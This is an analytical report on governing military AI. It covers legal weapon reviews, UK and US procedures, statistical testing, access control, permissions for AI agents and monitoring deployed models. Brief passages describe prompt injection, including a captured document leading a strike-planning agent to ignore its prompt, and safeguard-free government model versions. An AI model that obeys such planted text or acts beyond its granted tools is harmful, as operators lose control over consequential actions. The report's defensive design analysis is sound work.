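Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies whenever the state studies, develops, buys or adopts one. Reviewers ask, for example, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, whether troops can direct it at a military objective, and whether a specific treaty bans it.

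Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews, and Directive 3000.09 applies them when the Pentagon buys or modifies either autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. A munition exempt from the senior review therefore still needs a lawyer's approval.

Lawyers can settle most questions about a new bullet from its design. To judge whether troops can direct an AI weapon at a lawful target, a reviewer needs test results showing how often the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, and in what conditions. Those results apply only to conditions like those of the tests, so a munition that passes for open desert may fail for a town. Because Article 36 refers to "some or all circumstances", a reviewer can approve the weapon for the desert alone. That limit is effective only if it reaches the crew, preferably as a setting the weapon enforces.

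The treaty sets no method for these reviews and does not require states to publish them. It is also unclear whether a tool that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare. A cautious government would review such a tool anyway, since its errors can determine who gets attacked.

Lawyers are also under pressure to work faster. A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days is probably enough for a jammer that closely resembles one already in service, but it is very little time for an interceptor that picks its own targets if the lawyer has to question the test data. How much the deadline constrains lawyers depends largely on what counts as necessary information, because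 if they can insist on test results, the ten days don't begin until those results arrive.

### The British procedure

JSP 936, Britain's rules on military AI, covers many more systems than the American Directive 3000.09. Its first part, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), includes object recognition for surveillance, decision support, logistics planning and language models for personnel work. It excludes search engines and ordinary office assistants where the risk is low. A target-recommendation tool that falls outside Directive 3000.09 in the United States would have to meet JSP 936 in Britain.

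A project team must seek legal advice at the start and at relevant later stages. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) record that every team developing or using AI must also carry out an ethics risk assessment. More senior people must own the more serious risks. If the team rates a component's risk as "major" or higher, it should record why it chose AI over existing technology and get that reasoning agreed through the governance chain.

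In these rules, "must" means compulsory and "should" means recommended. Legal advice is compulsory. Recording the reason for choosing AI is only recommended, as is identifying other sources of information when a tool advises an operator. Teams may depart from requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. In its cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence describes the rules as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

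Britain publishes no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems. The Ministry of Defence holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, and that most concepts can be made safe and responsible by changing the system or its surroundings. A British team with a troubling project will therefore more often be told to change it than to stop. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major defence organisation has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance. Whether the procedure works will depend a good deal on those officers' ability to hold up a project that their own organisation wants.

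### The software pathway and its missing check

Most American targeting software never reaches the senior review, so its main approvals come from the purchasing process. The Pentagon requires software-heavy programmes to use its Software Acquisition Pathway, which has two phases. In the planning phase, programmes develop strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software. In the execution phase, they deliver frequent releases.

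Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the pathway's rules give a programme office enough direction to buy AI. They followed two invented programmes through the planning phase. One fuses imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and runs on equipment near the front with unreliable communications. The other is conventional software that works out fuel-efficient flight routes. They included it to show which problems are specific to AI. They rated the guidance as explicit, partial or absent for each of five "episodes", which covered data, testing, cybersecurity, upkeep and human oversight.

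For the targeting programme, only testing was rated "explicit", and that rating holds only if the office also finds and applies separate CDAO guidance. The other four episodes were rated "partial". Pentagon documents contain plenty of principles on human oversight, but none requires a planning document or decision point. Lugo and Davis conclude that the pathway has "no fixed mechanism" to verify, before the execution phase, that meaningful oversight is technically possible. The flight planner has no such check either, but it hardly needs one, because a human planner can recalculate a route from known inputs.

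A targeting programme could finish its planning with a test strategy and a cybersecurity plan but no decision on how a reviewer rejects a target or whether the software records the rejection. Adding those functions after engineers have built the interface costs more, and managers who are behind schedule will be tempted to leave them out.

The study examines only written rules. A single analyst did the rating, both programmes are fictional, and an experienced office might write an oversight plan even if no rule required it. But GAO found that some real projects had requirements out of line with the Responsible AI tenets, which is consistent with the study's results.

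The documents in the study date from November 2025 or earlier, and the Pentagon has since tightened its rules on using AI to develop software. An instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, which will help investigators. But these rules mainly cover AI that writes code, and they would not require a programme to show that a person can overrule the targeting model it is buying.

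Lugo and Davis recommend a separate branch of the pathway for AI programmes, with required content on oversight, data and upkeep. The official who approves the move to execution could close the worst gap sooner, and with a smaller change, by first requiring a written oversight plan. The plan would set out who approves what, on what evidence, and how they can refuse.

### What testing has to establish

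Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and check that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts.

Realistic test conditions are those in which troops will use the system, such as smoke, dust, darkness and a radio link that keeps dropping. A high score on clear daytime images is weak evidence of how the system will perform in these conditions. When Britain's Ministry of Defence buys a civilian robot or autonomous system that contains AI, it must identify how military use differs from the conditions the system was designed for, and test the AI for any drop in performance.

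Testing a system against an adapting enemy requires a team that plays the enemy and is free to change its methods between runs. If the detector learns to ignore inflatable tanks, the team can cover real tanks with nets or park them beside ambulances. A fixed set of decoys tests only whether the system can handle tricks that are already known. Testers cannot anticipate every countermeasure, so the directive also calls for proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly.

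Testers should try the system with the people who will use it. A developer's engineers know its quirks and will work around them without noticing, but a tired crew at the end of a night shift may not. Testers need to measure how the crew and the tool perform together, including how often the crew catches planted errors. The Air Force's published DASH results don't include that figure.

Someone also has to decide how many errors are acceptable. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, not as achieving the lowest possible risk. It assigns the research under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it contains no figures.

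### How many clean trials are enough

If a system makes errors at a true rate *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* trials without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%, or roughly 3/*n*.

Testers need 300 trials without an error to show, with 95% confidence, that a system's error rate is under 1%. They need 3,000 error-free trials to show that it is under 0.1%. If one error occurs, they need about 475 trials instead of 300 to support the 1% claim.

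A system that completes 300 trials without an error could have an error rate of 1% or 0.1%. Over the 13,000 targets reported for Operation Epic Fury, a 1% rate would mean 130 wrong targets and a 0.1% rate would mean 13.

Trials have to be independent, or the test report can mislead. Three hundred frames of one truck from one drone flight are closer to one trial than to 300. Testers also need to count trials separately for each condition, because a commander about to use the system in snow needs the error rate for snow. If they divide 300 trials equally between ten kinds of terrain and weather, each kind gets 30, and 30 trials without an error show only that the error rate in that condition is below about 10%.

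Firing 3,000 missiles to test a seeker is impractical, but testers can run that many trials with simulation and recorded video. The directive requires them to use automated tools whenever feasible. However, 3,000 simulated runs without an error put an upper limit only on the system's error rate in simulation. The real error rate may be higher if the simulator leaves out conditions that confuse the sensor, so testers need enough live trials to check that simulated and live results agree.

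### Why an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms

Detectors have a second problem that a headline accuracy figure doesn't show. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the software flags, and specificity is the share of other objects that it correctly does not flag. Suppose both are 95%, and the software scans 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are military targets.

| | Real targets | Other vehicles | Total |
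|---|---|---|---|
| Number scanned | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms (16%) are correct. The software misidentifies just one civilian vehicle in 20, but there are so many civilian vehicles that the false alarms outnumber the real targets five to one.

In a test on 100 targets and 100 other vehicles, the same software flags 95 targets and five other vehicles, so 95% of its alarms are right. Both this result and the earlier one are accurate, but only the earlier one describes what an analyst would face in a busy area. A test report should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the share of vehicles the testers assumed to be targets.

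In the busy area, spending 15 minutes reviewing each alarm would take almost 148 hours, or 19 people working one eight-hour shift each. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alarms to 99, and about half of all alarms would then be correct. Requiring confirmation from a second, independent sensor would also reduce false alarms, as long as the same shapes don't trigger both sensors. Either change would probably save more reviewer time than training people to review alarms faster.

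### Who runs the tests

The Pentagon made these demands on its testers while cutting the office that oversees them. In a memo of 28 May 2025, Hegseth reduced the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive) and ended the office's contractor support. The Pentagon said it made the cuts because an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, beyond what the law requires, that slowed the delivery of weapons. It expected to save more than $300 million a year.

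There are reasonable arguments for a smaller oversight office. The services run most operational tests themselves, so shrinking the office does not directly cancel any trials, and people also die when a good weapon arrives a year late. But each service wants its own weapons to pass, while the central office has no product to defend and reports to Congress.

The cuts also affect AI weapons more than one would guess from the staffing figures. Under Directive 3000.09, the office oversees the standards for testing autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of major programmes, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. Once a weapon has passed its first operational test, the services collect data and test later changes "as directed by" the office. If the office has too few staff to give much direction, the services can end up re-testing less even though no rule has changed. No public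 evidence appears to connect the cuts to a faulty AI system so far, but a smaller office would also be less likely to find a faulty system.

New organisations may take over some of the testing. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies the Pentagon's unmanned-systems office for developmental testing, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work beside the troops get realistic conditions and quick feedback. But a task force ordered to deploy drones by a certain date would also decide whether the drones are ready, which is a good reason to have someone outside it check the results.

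### Approving a system that keeps changing

One-time approval suits a shell or an aircraft engine because it stays much the same for years, but AI developers may retrain a model every few weeks. Retraining can change any of the model's answers, including ones that were right before.

Under Directive 3000.09, changes made after the first operational test must be tested appropriately to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. A big enough change in how the weapon moves between its operating states may require a new test of the whole system. The senior officials review the weapon again only if it "substantially" differs from the one they approved. The owner of a retrained model may not know whether the difference is substantial until somebody has tested it, so testing has to come before the decision about whether another review is needed.

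Lugo and Davis warn of "procedural flattening" in software on the purchasing pathway, where an office treats a material change to a model as an ordinary software update. They found no standard threshold in the guidance for deciding when a drop in performance requires retraining or fresh approval. They credit a White House budget office memo on buying AI with supporting government-held test data and performance standards that each new version must meet. But the memo appears to exclude national security systems, which would include a targeting tool, so the support may be weaker than their rating implies.

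The counter-drone memo would reduce repeated safety reviews. The Pentagon's announcement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says a service should review the safety of a configuration only once for each use, unless "a material change" brings new risk. A sensible reading would treat a retrained model as a new configuration, but a hurried office could decide that only hardware changes count.

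According to ExecutiveGov, the memo also requires an official who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. Officials don't have to explain an approval, so approving is easier for an official who has doubts. These terms come from the first version of the memo. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a "corrected copy" in November.

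The memo tells officials to give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests show low or manageable risk. This would suit AI well. Unlike a permanent approval, one that names the model version and expires after 90 days would force someone to review the system again. It would need a rule that the system stops or falls back to the previous version on the expiry date, because otherwise commanders will keep extending the approval.

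An office can also decide before fielding which changes trigger which tests. Lugo and Davis want programmes to write such triggers into their support plans. They might look like this:

| Change | What it can affect | Test before use |
|---|---|---|
| New alarm threshold or screen layout | How many alarms crews see and how they respond | Trial with operators |
| Retraining on new data | Any answer, including earlier correct ones | Full set of hidden test cases, plus the new conditions |
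| Replacement model from another supplier | All error rates, and which tasks the model refuses | All the original tests |
| Same model in a new region | Error rates and the share of real targets | Local trials |
| More permissions for an AI agent | Which steps people still decide | New classification, and senior review if the system is now autonomous |

Software can run most of the tests in the second row overnight if the government keeps a large set of labelled cases that the developer never sees. Testing each monthly update on 3,000 cases takes 36,000 runs a year, which would be impossible with live crews but is easy with recorded video. An office might therefore run the automated tests on every version and repeat the operator trials less often, or whenever the automated results change.

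Repeated testing raises the chance that a flawed system passes by luck. A model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If a developer submits 20 such versions, each facing fresh trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The office should therefore record every failed attempt and ask for a longer test after each one. It should also replace the hidden test cases from time to time, because a developer who learns which versions fail will gradually fit the model to the test.

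## Controlling who can use the system and for what

A test result is less informative when the users, data or tasks differ from those in the test. Access control keeps use within the tested limits. It needs several layers because a login can confirm a captain's identity, but not whether she knows how the tool fails or whether her job includes approving strikes.

### What each layer prevents and what it costs

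| Layer | What it prevents | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Outsiders getting in, and colleagues acting under a shared name | A card or digital key, and no access when it fails |
| Role | A budget analyst opening the strike functions | Delay when people change jobs or cover for a colleague |
| Training or certification | People relying on a tool whose errors they cannot recognise | Course time, and a shortage of qualified staff at first |
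| Network and classification level | Secret material reaching the internet or people without clearance | Separate terminals, and often older models |
| Data | Cleared users reading files unrelated to their work | Missing context, and requests to whoever owns the data |
| Permitted actions | Someone with permission to look also approving or changing things | Handovers between people, which are slow in a crisis |
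| Tools an AI agent may call | Software taking steps that nobody meant to delegate | More human approvals, so less labour saved |

Older security designs guarded the edge of a network and largely trusted anyone inside it. Under *zero trust*, designers assume that an intruder may already be inside, so the network checks the user, the device and the permission again for each resource. On a targeting platform, an officer who opened the map in the morning would have to pass another check before approving a strike in the afternoon. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy gives its components until the end of fiscal 2027 to reach a basic level of zero trust.

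Repeated checks need a working connection, which an enemy will try to jam. A unit should therefore decide in advance which permissions stay active if the connection is lost. For example, it could let people keep viewing data they had already opened but suspend all permissions to change the model or its settings.

The NDAA for fiscal 2026 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover model tampering, data leaks and prompt injection, in which text inside a document steers the model that reads it. Ordinary network security can miss these threats. The act also calls for a security framework for AI contractors. These provisions mainly concern attackers and careless handling, and do not specify which Pentagon staff should have access to which functions.

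### GenAI.mil: nearly everyone, but limited data

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chat platform, has very few controls based on a user's role. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) lets every Marine, civilian employee and contractor use it on government equipment. They may enter controlled unclassified information (sensitive but not secret, such as a maintenance plan), but not classified information, personal details or health records.

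The platform's models are cleared for Impact Level 5 (IL5), the highest level for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). IL5 describes the security of the hosting, so running a model on an IL5 network doesn't make it less likely to invent sources.

Use of GenAI.mil has grown quickly. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports about 80,000 users at the December 2025 launch and 1.5 million six months later. By late September 2026, more than two million people were using it in a single week, about two-thirds of the three million personnel it is meant to serve (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

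With so many users, control depends mostly on limits on what data they enter, and those limits depend on users knowing the rules. The Marine Corps notice mentions no filter that would stop an officer from pasting in a list of her soldiers' medical appointments. The rules have differed between tools, so someone who learned them on one platform could easily break them on another. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ*, written for an earlier chatbot, also barred export-controlled data, which the Marine Corps notice does not list.

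The Department of War offers all its employees free training on GenAI.mil, but the Marine Corps notice does not make training a condition of access. There is a reasonable case for keeping it optional, since most users want help with memos and travel forms, and a compulsory one-hour course for two million people would take two million working hours, roughly what 1,000 full-time employees work in a year. The case for optional training is much weaker for someone who summarises intelligence. A short test before a user can upload reports or build an agent would put the burden on the people whose mistakes could do more harm.

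### Classified networks and Maven

Secret work needs a separate network, and the main American one is SIPRNet. Its cloud services operate at Impact Level 6, and officials use Impact Level 7 for even more sensitive networks. Reports conflict on whether GenAI.mil has reached these levels. Edwards wrote in July 2026 that it already hosted tools from several companies at both levels. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) describes it as an Impact Level 5 platform for unclassified work, separate from the classified AI the Pentagon is developing for combat. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* mentions classified programmes, announced in May, for both higher levels. Edwards may have counted those programmes as part of GenAI.mil, since she also quotes the Pentagon's AI chief describing higher classification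 levels as a plan.

A classified network keeps out anyone without clearance, and its operators can cut the model off from the internet. But it does little to stop a cleared person from opening a file they don't need to see. It also slows updates, because engineers have to move each new model version onto the network and security staff have to approve it there.

Maven combines these layers on such a network. According to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025), a Marine must have SIPRNet access, register a digital certificate that proves their identity, and request an account. A person then reviews the request. Applicants who hear nothing within two business days can ask a local representative for help. The announcement lists videos, briefings and unit courses, but does not include completing them among the steps for getting an account.

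That first licence covered only named commands. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that since 1 October 2026 every Marine command, including the reserves, has been able to obtain Maven accounts on any network its people may use. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August training summit. Marines now also file routine situation reports in it, so people with no part in targeting have good reason to hold accounts.

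The portal's owners therefore have to decide separately who can open Target Workbench, one of its tools. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance writes that Maven can give different ranks and roles access to different data. This shows that the function exists, but not how units have configured it. Rank would be a poor basis for granting access, because a colonel in a budget office outranks the major who runs a targeting cell.

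Roles also go out of date when people change jobs. If postings last three years, about 33,000 of Maven's 100,000 users move every year. Unless somebody removes their old permissions, the longest-serving staff will accumulate the most access. The simplest remedy is to have every role expire when the posting ends and require the new commander to renew it.

The training layer may become easier to enforce. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, from the U.S. Army, describes adding Maven to officers' courses so that graduates know the system before they join their units. Once enough officers have qualified, the Army could require the course for nomination and approval rights without leaving cells short of staff.

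### When the answer is more sensitive than the data

Pentagon leaders want to loosen controls on access to data. Andrew Mapes, the deputy head of the CDAO, said in October 2026 that components are expected to share and expose their data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). His office's work covers 800 data sources and about three million users. Sharing helps because an analyst who cannot see a colleague's report may nominate a target that the colleague has already ruled out.

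AI makes sharing riskier because it combines sources so quickly. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the security company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A system has permission to read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the system produces a list of weaknesses that appears in none of the source files. Lee's company sells security products, but intelligence agencies dealt with this problem long before AI.

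Checking permissions file by file does not catch this. The platform also has to control its answers, for instance by treating any answer that combines readiness and deployment data as secret until a person has reviewed it. Because this would delay harmless answers too, the rule should cover only a few dangerous combinations of data.

The classification labels these checks rely on may soon come from AI too. In October 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered a small trial, to start within six months, of an Air Force system that helps classify information. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that if the system succeeds, it would become the single reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have historically made. The Air Force had complained of high error rates, excessive secrecy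 and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

A label that is too low defeats access control even when every other layer works, because the platform will give the document to people who shouldn't see it. If the system labelled one page in 1,000 too low, that would be 140,000 pages across the backlog. Human classifiers make mistakes too, so the trial should compare their labels with the system's on the same documents. It should also count labels that are too low separately from those that are too high, since labels that are too low expose secrets, while those that are too high keep information from people who need it.

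### Separating the duties

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no single person can complete it and conceal what they did. The table shows a hypothetical way to divide the work on a targeting platform. The "threshold" is the confidence score above which the software flags an object as a possible target.

| Role | Query | Nominate | Approve | Change thresholds | Update the model | Read logs |
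|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Own entries |
| Targeting officer | Yes | Yes | No | May request | No | Own cell's |
| Commander | Yes | No | Yes | Authorises | No | Own command's |
| Administrator | No | No | No | Enters authorised changes | Installs approved versions | Technical faults |
| Supplier engineer | Test data only | No | No | No | Delivers new versions | Technical faults |
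| Auditor | No | No | No | No | No | All |

Nobody in the table can edit or delete a log. Without that rule, the rest of the table would be worth much less.

An officer who could both nominate and approve targets could put one on the list and clear it without anyone else seeing the evidence, though the log would show the same name for both steps. Letting one person both approve targets and control the threshold for recommending them is worse. A commander under pressure to produce targets could lower the threshold, approve the weak candidates that the system then recommended, and restore the old setting. Each approval would look well supported unless a reviewer also had the history of the settings.

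An administrator who can both install a model and alter the logs could cause investigators to test the wrong version. The right to create accounts, which the table omits, needs the same care because an administrator who can assign roles can take the commander's role. A second administrator should confirm each new assignment of an approval role, and the commander should be notified.

Auditors cannot operate the system, because they would sometimes end up auditing their own work. An auditor account that can read every log is still valuable to a spy, because the logs reveal what the force is about to attack. The force can limit this risk by giving auditors access only to the logs they need for each inquiry.

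Small units will struggle to fill six roles, especially at night. If two roles have to merge, combining analyst and targeting officer does the least harm, because approval stays with someone else. In an emergency, a sealed account can grant a missing permission for a few hours if the user states a reason and someone outside the unit is alerted immediately. The account should never allow its user to change logs.

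### Permissions for AI agents

Edwards reports more than 100,000 custom agents on GenAI.mil, about one for every 17 users at the time. Many are probably little more than saved instructions for writing a routine document. Which tools the agents can call matters more than how many agents there are. An agent that can only read a manual and draft text has roughly the same risks as a chatbot, but one that can send orders or change a database can do harm before anyone reads its output.

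The spare-parts agent described earlier needs to read maintenance records and stock levels. It could place orders below a set price by itself and leave larger ones as drafts for a person. It doesn't need deployment plans, even though the officer who built it may have access to them. So the agent should have its own identity and a short list of permissions, instead of using its builder's login. The log will then also record the agent's actions separately from the officer's.

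An agent can also extend its permissions to the people who use it. If a general's staff build an agent that reads everything the general can, and then share it with the whole headquarters, a clerk can get answers from files the clerk cannot open. To prevent this, the platform should apply whichever permissions are narrower, the agent's or those of the person asking.

The safest design for the hypothetical strike-planning agent leaves out the tool that releases orders. Forbidding their release in the agent's prompt is weaker, because the model may misread the instruction, or a line in a captured document may lead the model to ignore it. Without the tool, the agent can still write a bad plan, but it cannot send it to the drones.

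Units will want wider permissions for AI agents because agents can save time. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk. Another cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures come from the developer and don't measure errors. Requiring a person to approve every step would lose much of the time saved, so approvals belong at steps that are hard to reverse, such as sending a report outside the unit.

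Edwards notes that the Pentagon is also testing agents that automate part of the security paperwork required before software can run on a military network. This could considerably shorten a slow process. Separation of duties should apply here too, so that the agent that drafts the evidence for a new system cannot approve it.

### Models with strong cyber abilities

Some suppliers release models with strong cyber abilities only to vetted users. A security team looking for flaws in its own network may send a model almost the same request as an attacker. The model often cannot distinguish the two requests by their wording, so the supplier checks who the user is.

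Defence bodies can therefore obtain versions that do more than the public ones, or models at an earlier date. Claude Gov, for example, had no safeguards that could block a prompt, and the National Security Agency reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model.

After an agency has been vetted, it still has to vet each named user, keep the model on an isolated test network, and list the systems the model may examine. Permission to find a flaw should be separate from permission to exploit it on somebody else's network. Exploiting it requires legal authority and a commander's approval. These internal limits matter more for cyber tools than for missiles, because Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber capabilities.

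Restricting a model's release also disadvantages defenders who lack access. A hospital or a small ally may run the same vulnerable software as the Pentagon but have to defend it with a weaker model. Suppliers can reduce this harm by giving defenders of essential services early access, although each organization added creates more accounts that an attacker could steal.

### When access is too tight

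Staff who cannot get a useful tool at work may use one on their phone instead. There seems to be no public count of how often this happens in the Pentagon, but there are reported problems that could lead to it. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, blamed low early use of GenAI.mil on confusion about where to find it, what it was for and which rules applied. Some users also complained that earlier government tools were more advanced, according to SOAA.

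Security checks take time as well. Work on a ChatGPT version for sensitive data began in February 2026, and an OpenAI official expected it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It arrived on 31 August. Military Times cites a former official who said such models need security testing involving the National Security Agency and the Defense Information Systems Agency. The testing is worthwhile for a tool that millions of people may use, but for about six months, anyone who preferred ChatGPT could use the public version at home.

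The rules against this have become more explicit. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that an instruction in force since September 2026 bars staff from putting non-public code, configuration files or technical drawings into AI services that the Pentagon neither runs nor has approved. Officials also want contracts for approved services to guarantee that government data and prompts will not be used to train outside models. In the Marine Corps, any command that wants its own generative AI tool must first get approval from the deputy commandant for information.

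A prohibition works better when an approved tool can do the same job. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* refers units to a list of common platforms so that they don't each have to buy their own. The list has to stay current because suppliers can add functions to approved products. Brandon Dixon, an executive at another security company, said at Hetrick's event that human resources staff at a hospitality firm had uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI. The firm had approved WhatsApp before it included the AI, so approval should cover named functions and lapse when the supplier adds a new one.

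### When access is too broad

A chat tool can also move into military planning in small steps. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for a US Southern Command exercise. According to Military Times, nine writers finished in six weeks a job that usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. This was an exercise, and the Pentagon advertises the platform for planning, so nobody appears to have broken a rule. But a staff that has learned to write exercise orders with the tool will want to use it for real ones.

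An officer might ask a classified chatbot to summarise the reports on a building, then to compare ten buildings, and then to rank them by importance. Each request looks like ordinary document work, but by the third the chatbot is recommending targets, and its testers may have examined only its summaries. An access rule based on job titles would not detect this change, because the officer is entitled to use the tool and read all the reports.

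General-purpose models are already used in Maven, a targeting platform. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that a government version of Grok had run in Maven during operations against Iran. The public record does not appear to show which functions it performed or what testing it underwent beforehand.

The best place for a control is where the chatbot's text enters the targeting cycle. The targeting platform can reject files from tools not approved for targeting, and label every model-written passage so that the approver knows to check it against the original report. Any direct connection between a chat tool and target lists should be off by default, and turning it on should count as a new use that needs its own tests and legal review. Officers could still copy the text by hand, so units also need a rule that a chatbot's ranking is never a reason to nominate a target.

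## Monitoring the system in use

Tests and access rules fit a system as it was when somebody approved it. A model can later become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the enemy adapts, the fighting moves or the incoming data changes. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a system that tested well can fail six months into operations for such reasons.

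The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires staff to check a model's performance "at an appropriate rate", but leaves each project to decide what that rate is. Staff must also check that the system is still working in the conditions for which it was designed. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, outlined in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, calls for continuous monitoring of drift (a change in a model's inputs or accuracy over time), changes in the operational context, human error, misuse and loss of skill. The toolkit is guidance, and GAO found that some projects did not know whether anyone would monitor them.

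### What to watch

Monitoring has to cover the model, its users and their working environment. Nearly every warning sign also has an innocent explanation, so staff should investigate an alert before drawing conclusions from it.

| Part | Measure | Sign of trouble | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Share of recommendations later confirmed as correct | Falls below the tested rate | A run of hard cases |
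| Model | Number of alerts and usual confidence score | Sudden jump or drop | The enemy has moved |
| Model | Answers on a fixed set of old images | Any change without an approved update | A harmless software patch |
| People | Time per approval | Shrinks as the queue grows | Simpler targets that day |
| People | Share of recommendations rejected | Near zero, or very different between reviewers | An accurate tool, or reviewers with different kinds of target |
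| People | Cases per hour and hours on shift | Rejections fall late in the shift | Easier cases at night |
| Surroundings | Link quality and time since last contact | Repeated dropouts | Hills or weather |
| Surroundings | Agreement between independent sensors | Radar and camera disagree about an object | A badly aligned camera |

Confirmed outcomes are the best evidence about the model, but they arrive late. Alert counts and confidence scores are available immediately, but they can show only that something has changed, not whether the model is now wrong. The fixed set of images helps narrow down the cause. If the answers on those images change, somebody has altered the software or the hardware it runs on. If they stay the same while accuracy in the field falls, the cause is probably in the sensors or the surroundings.

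Model updates complicate monitoring. The AutoPractices Project expects some systems to go through "tiny AI lifecycles" in the field, as they collect new data and their models are retrained on it. Every recommendation should therefore carry the version number of the model that produced it. A unit can also run a new version in the background alongside the old one for a few days and examine the cases where their outputs differ.

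Measures of how people use a system are easy to collect, but they can easily become unreliable. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards agency NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants warned about Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. If a commander demands that reviewers reject at least 5% of recommendations, they will reject 5% whether or not that many are wrong. Pop-up surveys won't help much either, since participants expected users to ignore them or to answer only when unhappy.

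Deception is the hardest problem to detect, because a good decoy produces the same high-confidence alert as a real target. Clues include disagreement between sensors and a sudden cluster of unusually easy targets where the enemy had previously been careful. Neither is conclusive, and a crew that has never seen a jammed or hacked system in training may attribute both to luck.

### How long a fault can go unnoticed

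Suppose that a tool misidentified 10% of targets in testing and that a unit can confirm the outcome of 20 recommendations a week. The unit sets an alert to go off if it finds five or more errors in a week. If the tool still performs as tested, the alert will go off by chance in about 4% of weeks, or roughly twice a year. If the error rate has doubled to 20%, the alert will go off in only 37% of weeks, so the unit will take nearly three weeks on average to notice. In the earlier example of 200 targets a day, the tool would make almost 400 extra wrong recommendations in that time.

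Lowering the threshold to four errors raises the chance of noticing the doubled error rate to 59% a week, but it also causes about seven false alarms a year, and after several of them staff will be slower to respond to the next alarm. Confirming more outcomes works better. With 100 confirmed outcomes a week and a threshold of 16 errors, the unit would notice the doubling in 87% of weeks and have only about two false alarms a year. How quickly a force can catch a failing model therefore depends heavily on how many analysts it assigns to checking results.

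### From the alert to the return to service

Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said it was often unclear what anyone was supposed to do after finding an anomaly. A unit can decide this before deployment with a plan along these lines.

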